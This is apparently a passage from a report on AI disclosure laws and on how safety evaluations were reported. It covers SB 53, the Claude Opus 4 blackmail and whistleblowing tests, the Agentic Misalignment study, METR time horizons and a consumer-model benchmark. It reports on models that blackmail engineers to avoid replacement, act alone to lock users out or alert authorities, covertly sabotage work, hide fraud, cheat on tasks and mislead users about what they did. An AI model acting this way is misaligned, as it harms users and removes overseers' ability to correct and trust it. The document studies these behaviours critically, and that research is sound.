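Three laws have since turned parts of these promises into legal duties. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet them.

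| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as agreed at signing | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations; the fullest duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Information about their safety protocols | A summary of their training data; under the code, summaries of safety reports where needed to assess or reduce risk |
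| When | The model report by the time of deployment | From 1 January 2027 | The code calls for a full safety report to the regulator by the time the model goes on the market |
| What they may withhold | Trade secrets and details that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Redactions on similar grounds | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |
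| What officials see | Summaries of risks from models used inside the company; reports of serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Incident reports within 72 hours | The full safety report under the code; technical documents on request |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

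California's law comes closest to dealing with the Gemini case, and it sets the deadline that the White House and Seoul texts lacked. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and describe how far outside evaluators took part. They can do this in a system card. A company that redacts part of its report must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as its reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the full text for five years.

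A company could still argue that an "experimental" release is exempt, because SB 53 does not count a model as deployed if the developer shares it with others mainly to develop or evaluate it. That argument would be hard to make for a model in a free app with hundreds of millions of users. The law also covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Google did not disclose how much it used to train Gemini 2.5 Pro, so outsiders could not have confirmed that the law covered it.

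The EU relies more on its regulator than on public scrutiny. Under the code, developers give the detailed report to the European Commission's AI Office, while the public may get a summary or nothing. A developer can therefore comply fully without publishing a report. The Commission gained the power to fine these developers only on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. Models already on the market when the duties began, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, have until August 2027 to comply.

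The American laws have also faced opposition from the federal government. A budget bill in 2025 included a proposed ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December President Donald Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for legislation to override them. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

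### Whether the laws changed what companies publish

Google's habits improved after the Gemini 2.5 episode. The model card for Gemini 3 Pro was available the day the model launched, 18 November 2025 (Willison, 2025). Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index page lists cards for a long series of models into August 2026, but its dates show when Google last updated each card, so they cannot prove that every card came out on time.

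It is hard to credit the laws with this, because the Gemini 3 Pro card came six weeks before California's SB 53 took effect and more than eight months before the EU could impose fines. Google may have been preparing for both laws, but it may equally have wanted to avoid more bad press or match its rivals. OpenAI had published a card for GPT-5 on launch day in August, before SB 53 was signed.

The laws' effect on safety frameworks is easier to see. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for the California law, which it would otherwise have had no reason to write. The laws have probably done more to stop companies from skipping system cards than to improve them. Google's first card, published in April, summarised neither the company's assessments of catastrophic risk nor the part outsiders played in them, but a card just as short could satisfy SB 53 if it included both.

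## Claude Opus 4 and the blackmail test, 2025

On 22 May 2025, two months after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, with a card of about 120 pages. Willison noted that this was nearly three times the length of the card for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic included a broad alignment assessment for the first time, and many of the headlines came from three paragraphs in it about blackmail. Most articles described the test fairly well, but the headlines made blackmail sound much more likely than Anthropic's evidence suggested.

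### The invented office

Anthropic's testers asked Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace the model with a new AI system, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The testers also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

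Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so more often when the emails implied that the new system did not share its values. Even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing Opus 4's values, the model used blackmail in 84% of test runs. Earlier Claude models did this less often.

Anthropic reported that Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical ways of arguing for its survival, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. To produce blackmail, the testers built a scenario in which the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. The 84% figure therefore does not show how often the model would choose blackmail if it could also object openly.

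Anthropic described extreme actions of this kind as "rare and difficult to elicit" in the final model, though more common than in earlier ones. This is consistent with the 84% figure, which measures how often the model resorted to blackmail in a scenario that testers had worked hard to find. Anthropic added that the behaviour did not appear to reflect a tendency in ordinary contexts, and that the model nearly always described its actions openly.

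The claim about ordinary use is based partly on Anthropic's reviews of how the model acted in training and in pilot use before release. Such reviews could catch a common behavior but are much weaker evidence against one that might occur once in several million conversations.

### Reports to the authorities

A second passage covers what Anthropic called "high-agency behavior". Testers placed Opus 4 in scenarios where its users were committing serious wrongdoing, gave it access to a command line, and added an instruction such as "take initiative" or "act boldly". The model often locked users out of systems or sent mass emails to journalists and law enforcement.

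In Anthropic's example, the model worked for a simulated drug company and found evidence that executives planned to falsify clinical trial safety data. A simulated user had asked a simple, loosely related question. Before the user could intervene, Opus 4 emailed a summary to American regulators and copied in a news organisation. It had been instructed to follow its conscience even where that conflicted with routine procedures.

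Anthropic gave no rate for this behaviour. It ran a classifier over 414 transcripts of automated tests to find surprising, high-impact actions that no one had directly prompted. The classifier found 58 cases for Opus 4, 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 36 for Sonnet 4. These counts include many kinds of action besides whistleblowing, and Anthropic warned that the absolute numbers depended on its largely arbitrary choice of test instructions. The comparison between models suggests a moderate increase in an existing tendency.

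Anthropic thought such reporting might be appropriate in principle but could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information. The company advised users to be careful with instructions that invite bold action.

Much of this context was missing from the discussion on launch day. Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, posted on X that if the model thought a user was doing something "egregiously immoral" it would contact the press or regulators, or try to lock the user out. According to VentureBeat, developers were furious, and one said he would never give the model access to his computer. VentureBeat first called the behaviour a "feature", then corrected the article because Anthropic had not designed it intentionally.

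Bowman deleted the post, saying that people were taking it out of context and that the behaviour was "not possible in normal usage". This was true enough for someone chatting with Claude on Anthropic's website, but too strong a claim for businesses that build their own agents, since they choose the tools and instructions. Anthropic had also seen similar, somewhat less extreme actions with subtler instructions.

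Within ten days, the developer Theo Browne had built SnitchBench, a benchmark that runs similar tests on other models. Willison (2025) tried it and concluded in *How often do LLMs snitch?* that the problem was less particular to Claude 4 than people may have assumed.

### What 84% of test runs means

The 84% blackmail rate comes from a test, but it is easy to misread as the rate in normal use. If businesses gave Opus 4 ten million tasks in a month, a reader who made this mistake would expect 8.4 million blackmail attempts.

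A better estimate must first account for how many of those tasks resemble the test. The model would have to learn that someone plans to replace it, find damaging information about that person, have a way to send a threat, and have no other way to object. If one task in a million meets these conditions, there would be ten such tasks, and a model that behaved as it did in the test would attempt blackmail in about eight of them. If one task in a billion does, the expected number of attempts falls below 0.01.

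Both of these frequencies are made up. Anthropic did not estimate the real one and could not have done so from the test. Even the eight attempts may be too many, because real offices usually leave a model other options. But the calculation is no reason to ignore the result. A company about to put an agent in such a position would have good reason to worry about the 84% rate, however rare the position is elsewhere.

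*New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* (Shibu, 2025), a story in the business magazine Entrepreneur, shows how the misreading happens. The subheading correctly states that Opus 4 chose blackmail 84% of the time when the choice was between blackmail and deactivation. The headline turns this result into a prediction about the reader, even though Claude probably has no affair to use against the reader, and closing a chat window does not shut the model down.

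### How large outlets reported the test

Three other stories from the days after the release show how much of the set-up reached a general audience: the BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), and Fortune's *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (Nolan, 2025).

| Story | Said the scenario was fictional | Said the testers had removed alternatives | How it gave the rate |
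|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | Yes | Yes | No figure; "often", but also "rare and difficult to elicit" |
| Axios | Partly; it mentioned "fictional emails" | No | No figure; "on multiple occasions" |
| Nolan, Fortune | Yes, and "highly contrived" | Yes | No figure; "in most of these scenarios" |
| Shibu, Entrepreneur | It called it a "test scenario" | It named the two choices | 84% "of the time" |

The BBC's account was the most complete. It explained that the model preferred ethical means when it had more options, and reported Anthropic's conclusion that the findings did not amount to a major new risk. Fortune's article was also sound, although "most of these scenarios" is slightly inaccurate, because the 84% figure counts repeated runs of one version of the scenario. The BBC, Axios and Fortune avoided the most obvious misreading by leaving out that figure, but their readers could not tell how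 strong the result was.

The headlines were less careful. The BBC's mentions only one of the test's conditions, that someone tells the model it will be removed. Fortune's doesn't indicate that the engineer and the affair were invented. Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* opens by saying that the model can blackmail developers and "isn’t afraid to use" that ability, and only then explains that the company was fictional.

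Axios also changed the meaning of a quotation by shortening it. Apollo Research had tested an early version of Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it. Axios quoted Apollo on the model's attempts to write self-propagating worms, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes to future copies of itself, but ended the quotation just before Apollo's qualification that these attempts "would likely not have been effective in practice". Axios did say that Apollo had tested an early version.

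Some coverage understated a different problem. Anthropic wrote that many of its most concerning findings involved early versions that obeyed harmful instructions, including requests to help plan terrorist attacks. The company had accidentally left a relevant dataset out of training, and it believed that restoring the dataset, along with other changes, had largely solved the problem. Fortune reported this, but the BBC and Axios did not. Obeying malicious users is a less surprising story than blackmail, but it was probably the more practical danger at the time.

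### Sixteen models in "Agentic Misalignment"

In June 2025 Anthropic published a follow-up study, *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reported these figures for blackmail:

| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
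| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

The study is good evidence that the behaviour was not unique to Claude. Its rate for Opus 4 also differed from the 84% found in the version of the scenario described in May, which is another reason to distrust any single rate.

The researchers also tested for corporate espionage and ran an extreme scenario in which a model could let an executive die. A majority of models took actions that led to the death when they faced both replacement and a conflict of goals. The researchers called this scenario "extremely contrived". They also acknowledged that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, while real deployments usually offer other options.

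### What later Claude models scored

By May 2026, Anthropic could report in *Teaching Claude why* that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored zero on the blackmail test. The longer technical version, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), describes how the company achieved this and gives some reasons for caution.

Kutasov and colleagues traced the problem mainly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of the relevant training for Claude 4 had consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. They think that when Opus 4 was acting alone in an office scenario with access to secrets, it treated the instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters from its original training text. In a related test on sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

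The researchers trained Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but its average rate of bad behaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advises a person facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well and also improved the model's behaviour in other situations.

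A blackmail rate of zero is therefore stronger evidence of good behavior for some models than for others. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and says it did not train any other released model on such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 did.

Contamination is another problem, because the blackmail test has been widely discussed online since 2025 and newer models may have learned about it in training. Anthropic had already met this problem with Opus 4. An early version imitated a deceptive AI from one of the company's own published experiments, so Anthropic could no longer rely on tests based on that work. A blackmail rate of zero in the original scenario is a good result for that scenario, but tests the model could not have read about provide better evidence.

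Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for new failures in models from six developers, again in simulations. They found models secretly altering code, helping a user hide fraud, mislabelling data and coaching employees to disclose confidential information. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, while ten of the other models never did so in a combined 200 runs. Lynch and colleagues advised against ranking the models by these rates because they had adjusted their scenarios to some models more than others.

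### Are the tests too contrived?

The most detailed criticism came from *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. It compared research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers do not want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers were excited when a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. They relied on such anecdotes until the psychologist Herb Terrace systematically recorded his own chimpanzee and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

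Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in the AI research: too many anecdotes, too few control conditions, unclear theories, and language that credits models with intentions. They criticise the blackmail study in particular because its scenario blocked other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They conclude that the study shows models can behave this way but gives little evidence of how prone they are to it, since nobody knows what they would have done in a less contrived situation. They compare this to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly but may be harmless offstage. They also complain that newspapers report such work with references to Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

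Anthropic repeated the blackmail test, published a rate and compared models, so the test was not an anecdote like the CAPTCHA story. The criticism that it was contrived is much stronger. Kutasov and colleagues later gave that criticism some support by suggesting that the model had responded to the scenario as if it were a story.

The usual reply is that testers have to create a rare situation to study it. Car makers crash cars into walls for the same reason, not to measure how often accidents happen. Jan Leike, who led Anthropic's safety work, told Axios that findings like these justified robust testing and that more capable models would also be more able to do harm. Lynch and colleagues add that a concrete example of a failure lets developers measure it and build safeguards. They also cite a case outside testing in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer who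 had rejected its code.

The best evidence for this reply is that the blackmail test was one of the results that led Anthropic to look for a gap in its safety training. That gap turned out to affect behaviour well beyond blackmail. The actor comparison is also less reassuring than it sounds because, as Mitchell accepted in the CAPTCHA debate, role-play can do real damage. This makes a strong case for running contrived tests, but it doesn't justify a headline that presents the result as a forecast. Summerfield and colleagues, who take the risks seriously, mainly asked for better controls and more careful wording.

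### Whether candour cost Anthropic

Goldman (2025), in her Fortune newsletter *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, praised Anthropic for publishing the findings but worried that the backlash would teach other companies to say less. The comparison with GPT-4.1 supports her concern. OpenAI released the model in April without a system card, and two months later it resorted to blackmail in 80% of runs in Anthropic's study. In May, though, the alarming headlines were about Claude, because Anthropic had looked for the behaviour and published what it found.

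Google also drew criticism for not publishing a report, including accusations that it had broken its promises, and Nolan's May article credited Anthropic with publishing a full safety report when some rivals had not. But a story about a late report is much easier to forget than one about an AI attempting blackmail. A year later, when Anthropic explained how it had fixed the problem, Euronews published *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026). The headline mentions the attempts and one suspected cause, but not the fix.

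On this evidence, Anthropic probably got worse headlines for disclosing this behaviour than its rivals got for saying nothing about it. The benefits went largely to others, since researchers, regulators and even competitors can use the findings. Goldman quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who said that the people who need such information are "a minority in the world", specialists trying to keep track of the technology.

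Anthropic continued to publish such findings. Within a month it released the study of 16 models, which also showed that its rivals' models had the same problem, and its later system cards grew longer. The effect on other companies is harder to observe, because a developer that decides not to run an embarrassing test leaves no trace of the decision. Developers can still avoid such headlines most easily by not running these tests, and California's law may well not require them to report a blackmail test set in a fictional office.

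More careful reporting would reduce the penalty, and some outlets have done this. In July 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported that Claude had disobeyed Anthropic's chief executive and coached an employee in whistleblowing. The Bureau stated in the first sentence that this had happened in a research scenario, and in the second that the chief executive was fictional.

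## GPT-5, talk of a slowdown, and the models most people use

The best-known coverage of GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, understated AI progress, whereas headlines about Claude Opus 4 had made a rare behaviour sound likely. Several writers took GPT-5's disappointing launch as a sign that progress was stalling, although OpenAI's system card included an outside measurement showing that it had continued at its usual pace. Far more capable models followed within a year. Many users were still right to be unimpressed by what they saw, partly because few of them were using the strongest models.

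### The launch and the system card

GPT-5 was a set of models under one name. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model (trained to work through a problem at length before answering) for harder ones, and a router that picks between them for each message. OpenAI presented the fast model as the successor to GPT-4o and the reasoning model as the successor to o3.

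Many users reacted badly to the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI removed older models that people had grown attached to, and Fast Company (2025) reported confusion and anger on social media. Subscribers on the $20 plan also complained about tighter usage limits. By 10 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was defending higher limits for reasoning models and warning that they would require "capacity trade-offs" (Dataconomy, 2025).

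The system card showed uneven improvements over earlier models. On questions typical of ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing switched on, the new fast model made 26% fewer factual errors per claim than GPT-4o, and the new reasoning model made 65% fewer than o3. On short factual questions without web access, the reasoning model got 55% right and o3 got 54%. When testers broke the model's browsing tools, it misled users about what it had done in 11% of cases, compared with 61% for o3. ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI product, still scored higher than GPT-5 on two tests of engineering work.

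### METR's time horizon

METR, whose team had run the CAPTCHA test, spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5's reasoning model. It concluded that the model was far from being able to replicate itself without human help or speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. It also estimated the model's time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes, compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) had introduced this measure in March. It expresses a task's difficulty as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the model on each task six times and fits a curve relating the model's success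 rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate.

In a simple form, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the predicted success rate, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has GPT-5's horizon of 135 minutes, and b is 1, a value chosen here to keep the arithmetic easy.

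| Time a person needs | t/h | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1/9 | 90% |
| 45 minutes | 1/3 | 75% |
| 2 hours 15 minutes | 1 | 50% |
| 6 hours 45 minutes | 3 | 25% |
| 20 hours 15 minutes | 9 | 10% |

Someone who needs the model to succeed four times out of five would have to limit it to tasks of about 34 minutes, a quarter of the headline figure.

METR found that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore does not mean that the model has an even chance on every task.

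METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, based on how long they take people. Many readers mistake it for how long an AI can work unattended, but agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's tasks are also self-contained and come with clear instructions, so other readers are wrong to assume that a model with a two-hour horizon can do any two-hour piece of office work. The people METR timed knew little about the background, much like a new hire, and an employee who already knows the code would often be quicker.

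The figure also depends heavily on the kind of work. One of the measure's main authors reported in a January 2026 post that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and operating a computer (METR, 2026). At that ratio, a model with a two-hour horizon in software would manage one to three minutes of such work. The author added that some jobs are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR cannot measure horizons at 99% reliability, which would take about 300 varied tasks at each length.

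Small differences between models' time horizons mean little. METR's 95% range for GPT-5 ran from 65 minutes to 4 and a half hours. When METR re-estimated the model's horizon on a larger set of tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it rose from 138 minutes to 214. Statistical choices also affect the estimates. A March analysis from METR (2026) found that capping tasks at 8 hours would lower the 50% horizons by 10 to 15%.

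The trend over several years is more reliable, because horizons have grown from seconds to hours. Between 2019 and early 2025 they doubled about every seven months. At that rate, o3's 90 minutes in mid-April 2025 would have become about 130 minutes by the time of GPT-5's release, and METR measured 135. METR also looked for signs that GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming. Its *Progress Report* (2025) concluded that this was unlikely, though METR's monitoring caught many cases of the model cheating on tasks.

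Some critics think the measure overstates what the models can do. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of METR's tasks, the half that most resembles real work, and argues that this should have been the main result. METR agrees that its tasks are tidier than most jobs and that agents do worse on messy ones. This is a good reason not to equate a two-hour horizon with two hours of a professional's work, but a low success rate at one point in time doesn't show whether progress has slowed.

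### The slowdown stories

The first reviews of GPT-5 were measured. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), a launch-day story in the news outlet Puck, reported that the model matched its rivals on several benchmarks but did not decisively beat them, and that xAI's Grok 4 was well ahead on one. In *GPT-5*, Willison (2025) wrote after two weeks of early access that the model was "not a dramatic departure" from earlier ones but "rarely screws up".

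Five days after the launch, Cal Newport, a computer science professor at Georgetown University, made a broader argument in the New Yorker essay *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* In 2020, OpenAI researchers had found that language models improved predictably as they grew and trained on more data. GPT-3 and GPT-4 seemed to confirm this, and many people in the industry expected that ever-larger models would eventually match humans at most tasks.

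Then the returns appeared to shrink. Newport cited reports that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved much less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. xAI trained Grok 3 on 100,000 advanced chips, but it did not clearly beat its competitors. Companies turned to post-training, which refines a model after its initial training, for example by rewarding it for succeeding at particular kinds of task or letting it spend longer on an answer. Newport compared this to souping up a Camry, and wrote that "no amount of tweaking will turn it into a Ferrari".

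On this view, GPT-5 was more like a software update than a new generation. Newport accepted that it wrote better code but considered such gains narrow. He cited two studies in which reasoning models failed once puzzles became more complex or less like their training data. Newport concluded that if the sceptics were right, AI tools would make "steady but gradual advances" over the next few years and might not greatly disrupt the job market.

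Newport described the launch accurately. One reviewer found GPT-5 better at programming a chess game but worse than GPT-4o at designing a birthday invitation, and Reddit users began complaining within hours. GPT-5 improved only slightly on o3 and continued the recent line of post-trained models. Newport was also right that company leaders had raised expectations far above what they delivered. In his blog post on the essay, *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, he recalls Altman's claim that AI could rival a job seeker with a PhD. In an NPR interview quoted in Georgetown University's *Professor Cal Newport Featured on NPR’s All Things Considered*, he said people had been promised a transformative technology and GPT-5 "just wasn’t that".

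Newport's argument was weakest where it inferred the pace of progress from one launch. He discussed OpenAI's benchmark charts but not METR's result, which was in the system card and was directly relevant. He also compared the step to GPT-5 with the leap to GPT-4, although OpenAI had released several reasoning models in between. On METR's revised estimates, the time horizon was 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4, 121 minutes for o3 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. GPT-5's horizon was therefore less than twice as long as o3's but about 60 times as long as GPT-4's. Most of that improvement came in the intermediate releases, which Newport himself said the general public found hard to follow.

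Other writers misunderstood the product. An article from the University of Edinburgh about whether AI had just plateaued said the router could pass users' questions to OpenAI's previous leading models. It speculated that the new reasoning model might only be another way of controlling existing ones. But the system card lists the models behind the router as new and gives separate test results for them.

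### What the next year showed

METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a successor to GPT-5 that OpenAI released in November 2025, and again found the result on trend. In January 2026 METR revised its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 5 hours 20 minutes. It also estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the older set of tasks. METR warned that the change of tasks accounted for some of this difference.

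In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of 12 hours. On 8 May, nine months after the talk of a plateau, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its list. METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the best models, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Progress was even faster in mathematics, and it showed that post-training had gone beyond minor tweaks. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics, followed on 20 November.

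Newport's argument that the gains were narrow has held up better. METR's tasks are mostly technical, and METR acknowledged in its January post that companies train models extensively on work a computer can grade, so a benchmark made of such tasks tends to overestimate performance elsewhere. But METR also found similar exponential growth in other fields, starting from different levels. The evidence therefore counts against a general stall, but many people may still see little improvement in the things they ask a chatbot to do.

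### Few people used the better models

Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model had to choose it from a menu. On 10 August 2025, Altman said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% before the launch to 7%. Among subscribers to the $20 Plus plan, it had risen from 7% to 24%. Willison (2025) remarked that the figures showed "quite how few people" had used the menu to move up from GPT-4o.

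On a typical day before the launch, more than 99% of free users and more than 90% of Plus subscribers did not use a reasoning model, though the share who had ever tried one must have been higher. For someone who had used only GPT-4o, the new reasoning model would have been a large step up. But most people still got the fast model most of the time, and its error rate had fallen much less.

OpenAI later undid part of the change. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, the company's release notes of 11 December 2025 announced the end of automatic switching to reasoning for free users and those on Go, a cheaper subscription. Both groups would get GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest of the new models, by default. Gizmodo attributed this to cost. The Decoder thought it more likely that most users did not want to wait, since reasoning models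 can take minutes to answer. The December change affected hundreds of millions of people. Altman's figure of 7% predates it and may well overstate how many free users relied on reasoning afterwards.

ChatGPT users still get different models depending on their plan. According to a late 2026 list on the vendor blog Airefs, free users get limited access to GPT-6 Luna, Plus subscribers get GPT-6 Sol, and subscribers paying $100 a month or more get GPT-6 Astra. The same page reports more than 50 million paying consumers, a figure OpenAI last repeated in March. Most people who use ChatGPT therefore do not use OpenAI's best model, and many may not know that they are using a lesser one.

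People also ask models for different things. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's data on 100,000 anonymised conversations, the share of work-related messages on consumer accounts fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. A model that has become much better at restructuring a large program may seem unchanged to someone who wants a recipe or advice about a difficult relative.

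### Karpathy's two groups

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, combined these points in a widely shared post in April 2026. He described two groups who talk past each other. The first tried a free version of ChatGPT, perhaps a year earlier, and still laughs at its mistakes. The second pays for the best agents, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, and uses them professionally for programming, mathematics or research. People in the second group have watched agents finish work that would have taken them days, so they take AI's progress and its dangers much more seriously.

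Karpathy argued that a subscription alone does not move a person from the first group to the second, because the largest gains are in technical work. He gave two reasons for these gains. First, a computer can check whether a program passes its tests, so developers can automatically reward a model for every success and train it on huge numbers of attempts. Essays and advice are much harder to score this way. Second, technical work is worth more to business customers, so companies assign more staff to improving it.

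Willison (2026) illustrated the first half of the argument with ChatGPT's voice mode. When asked for its knowledge cutoff, voice mode gave April 2024, which suggested a GPT-4o-era model. Models' answers about themselves are not always accurate, but Karpathy also thought OpenAI had neglected the feature. Willison pointed out that people naturally expect that the AI they can talk to "should be the smartest AI". Someone who posted voice mode's answer to a trick question in April 2026 was showing the output of a model about two years old.

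Karpathy's explanation fits Altman's figures and METR's results well. It is less convincing if it implies that people who laugh at AI's mistakes would stop once they used the best model. A later benchmark provides a way to check that implication.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy. The researchers, all at Google, started from viral posts that mocked AI mistakes and wrote new questions of the same kind. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

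The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues used these answers to calculate how often a single answer was right, how often a model would get at least one right answer in 16 tries at a family (four at each question), and how often all 16 would be right.

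| Model | Single answer right | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 100% | 49.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% |

The models score almost the same in the "at least one" column, which measures what they can do at their best, but their scores are far apart in the last column, which measures what a user can count on every time.

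Most of this supports Karpathy. GPT-6 Luna, the model on the free plan, gets a family entirely right about a quarter of the time, while the best OpenAI model does so more than nine times in ten. Newer models also do better. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 ten weeks after Fable 5.1, and its floor was 24 percentage points higher. More reasoning helps too. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% on the last measure at low effort and 67.6% at its highest setting, and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash fell from 44.7% to 8.0% when it did not reason. Kelly and colleagues ran the models in the table at their highest settings, so people who get quick default answers probably see more mistakes than the table's scores suggest.

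Even the strongest models failed some questions about mugs and coloured letters, so a person with the most expensive subscription could still post a genuine and embarrassing error. The ease of checking answers does not fully explain where models have improved. Anyone can check a count of mugs, yet errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. More reasoning barely reduced these errors. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its floor fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only 3.1 on vision. Karpathy's second cause, commercial priorities, may account for some of the difference.

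People found almost the reverse order of difficulty. They did worst on logical deduction, which the models nearly always solved, and did well at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the models' weakest tasks. People who judge a model by human standards will therefore tend to overrate it after seeing it produce a proof and underrate it after seeing it miscount.

Like the blackmail rate, these scores do not show how often a model fails in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues included only questions that at least one of the models they used while writing the exam had failed, and they also looked for failures with "shock value".

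People also got some of the "easy for people" questions wrong. Four people each tried one question from every family without tools, and 90.8% of their answers were right, even though the researchers had already dropped questions that fewer than three of the four could solve. The best models were more accurate than that on a single try. Nobody tested whether people would get all 16 tries right, so the exam doesn't show that models are less consistent than people, only that they are less consistent than users might expect.

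### How both sides can be right

Small error rates add up when every answer has to be correct. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes fell at random, a 97.8% chance of success on each try would give it a 70% chance of getting 16 in a row. Its actual score of 92.4% is higher because it repeatedly gets the same few questions wrong. GPT-5 showed the same pattern on METR's two-hour tasks, where it always solved some and never solved others. Two people who use the same model for different tasks can therefore form opposite opinions of it.

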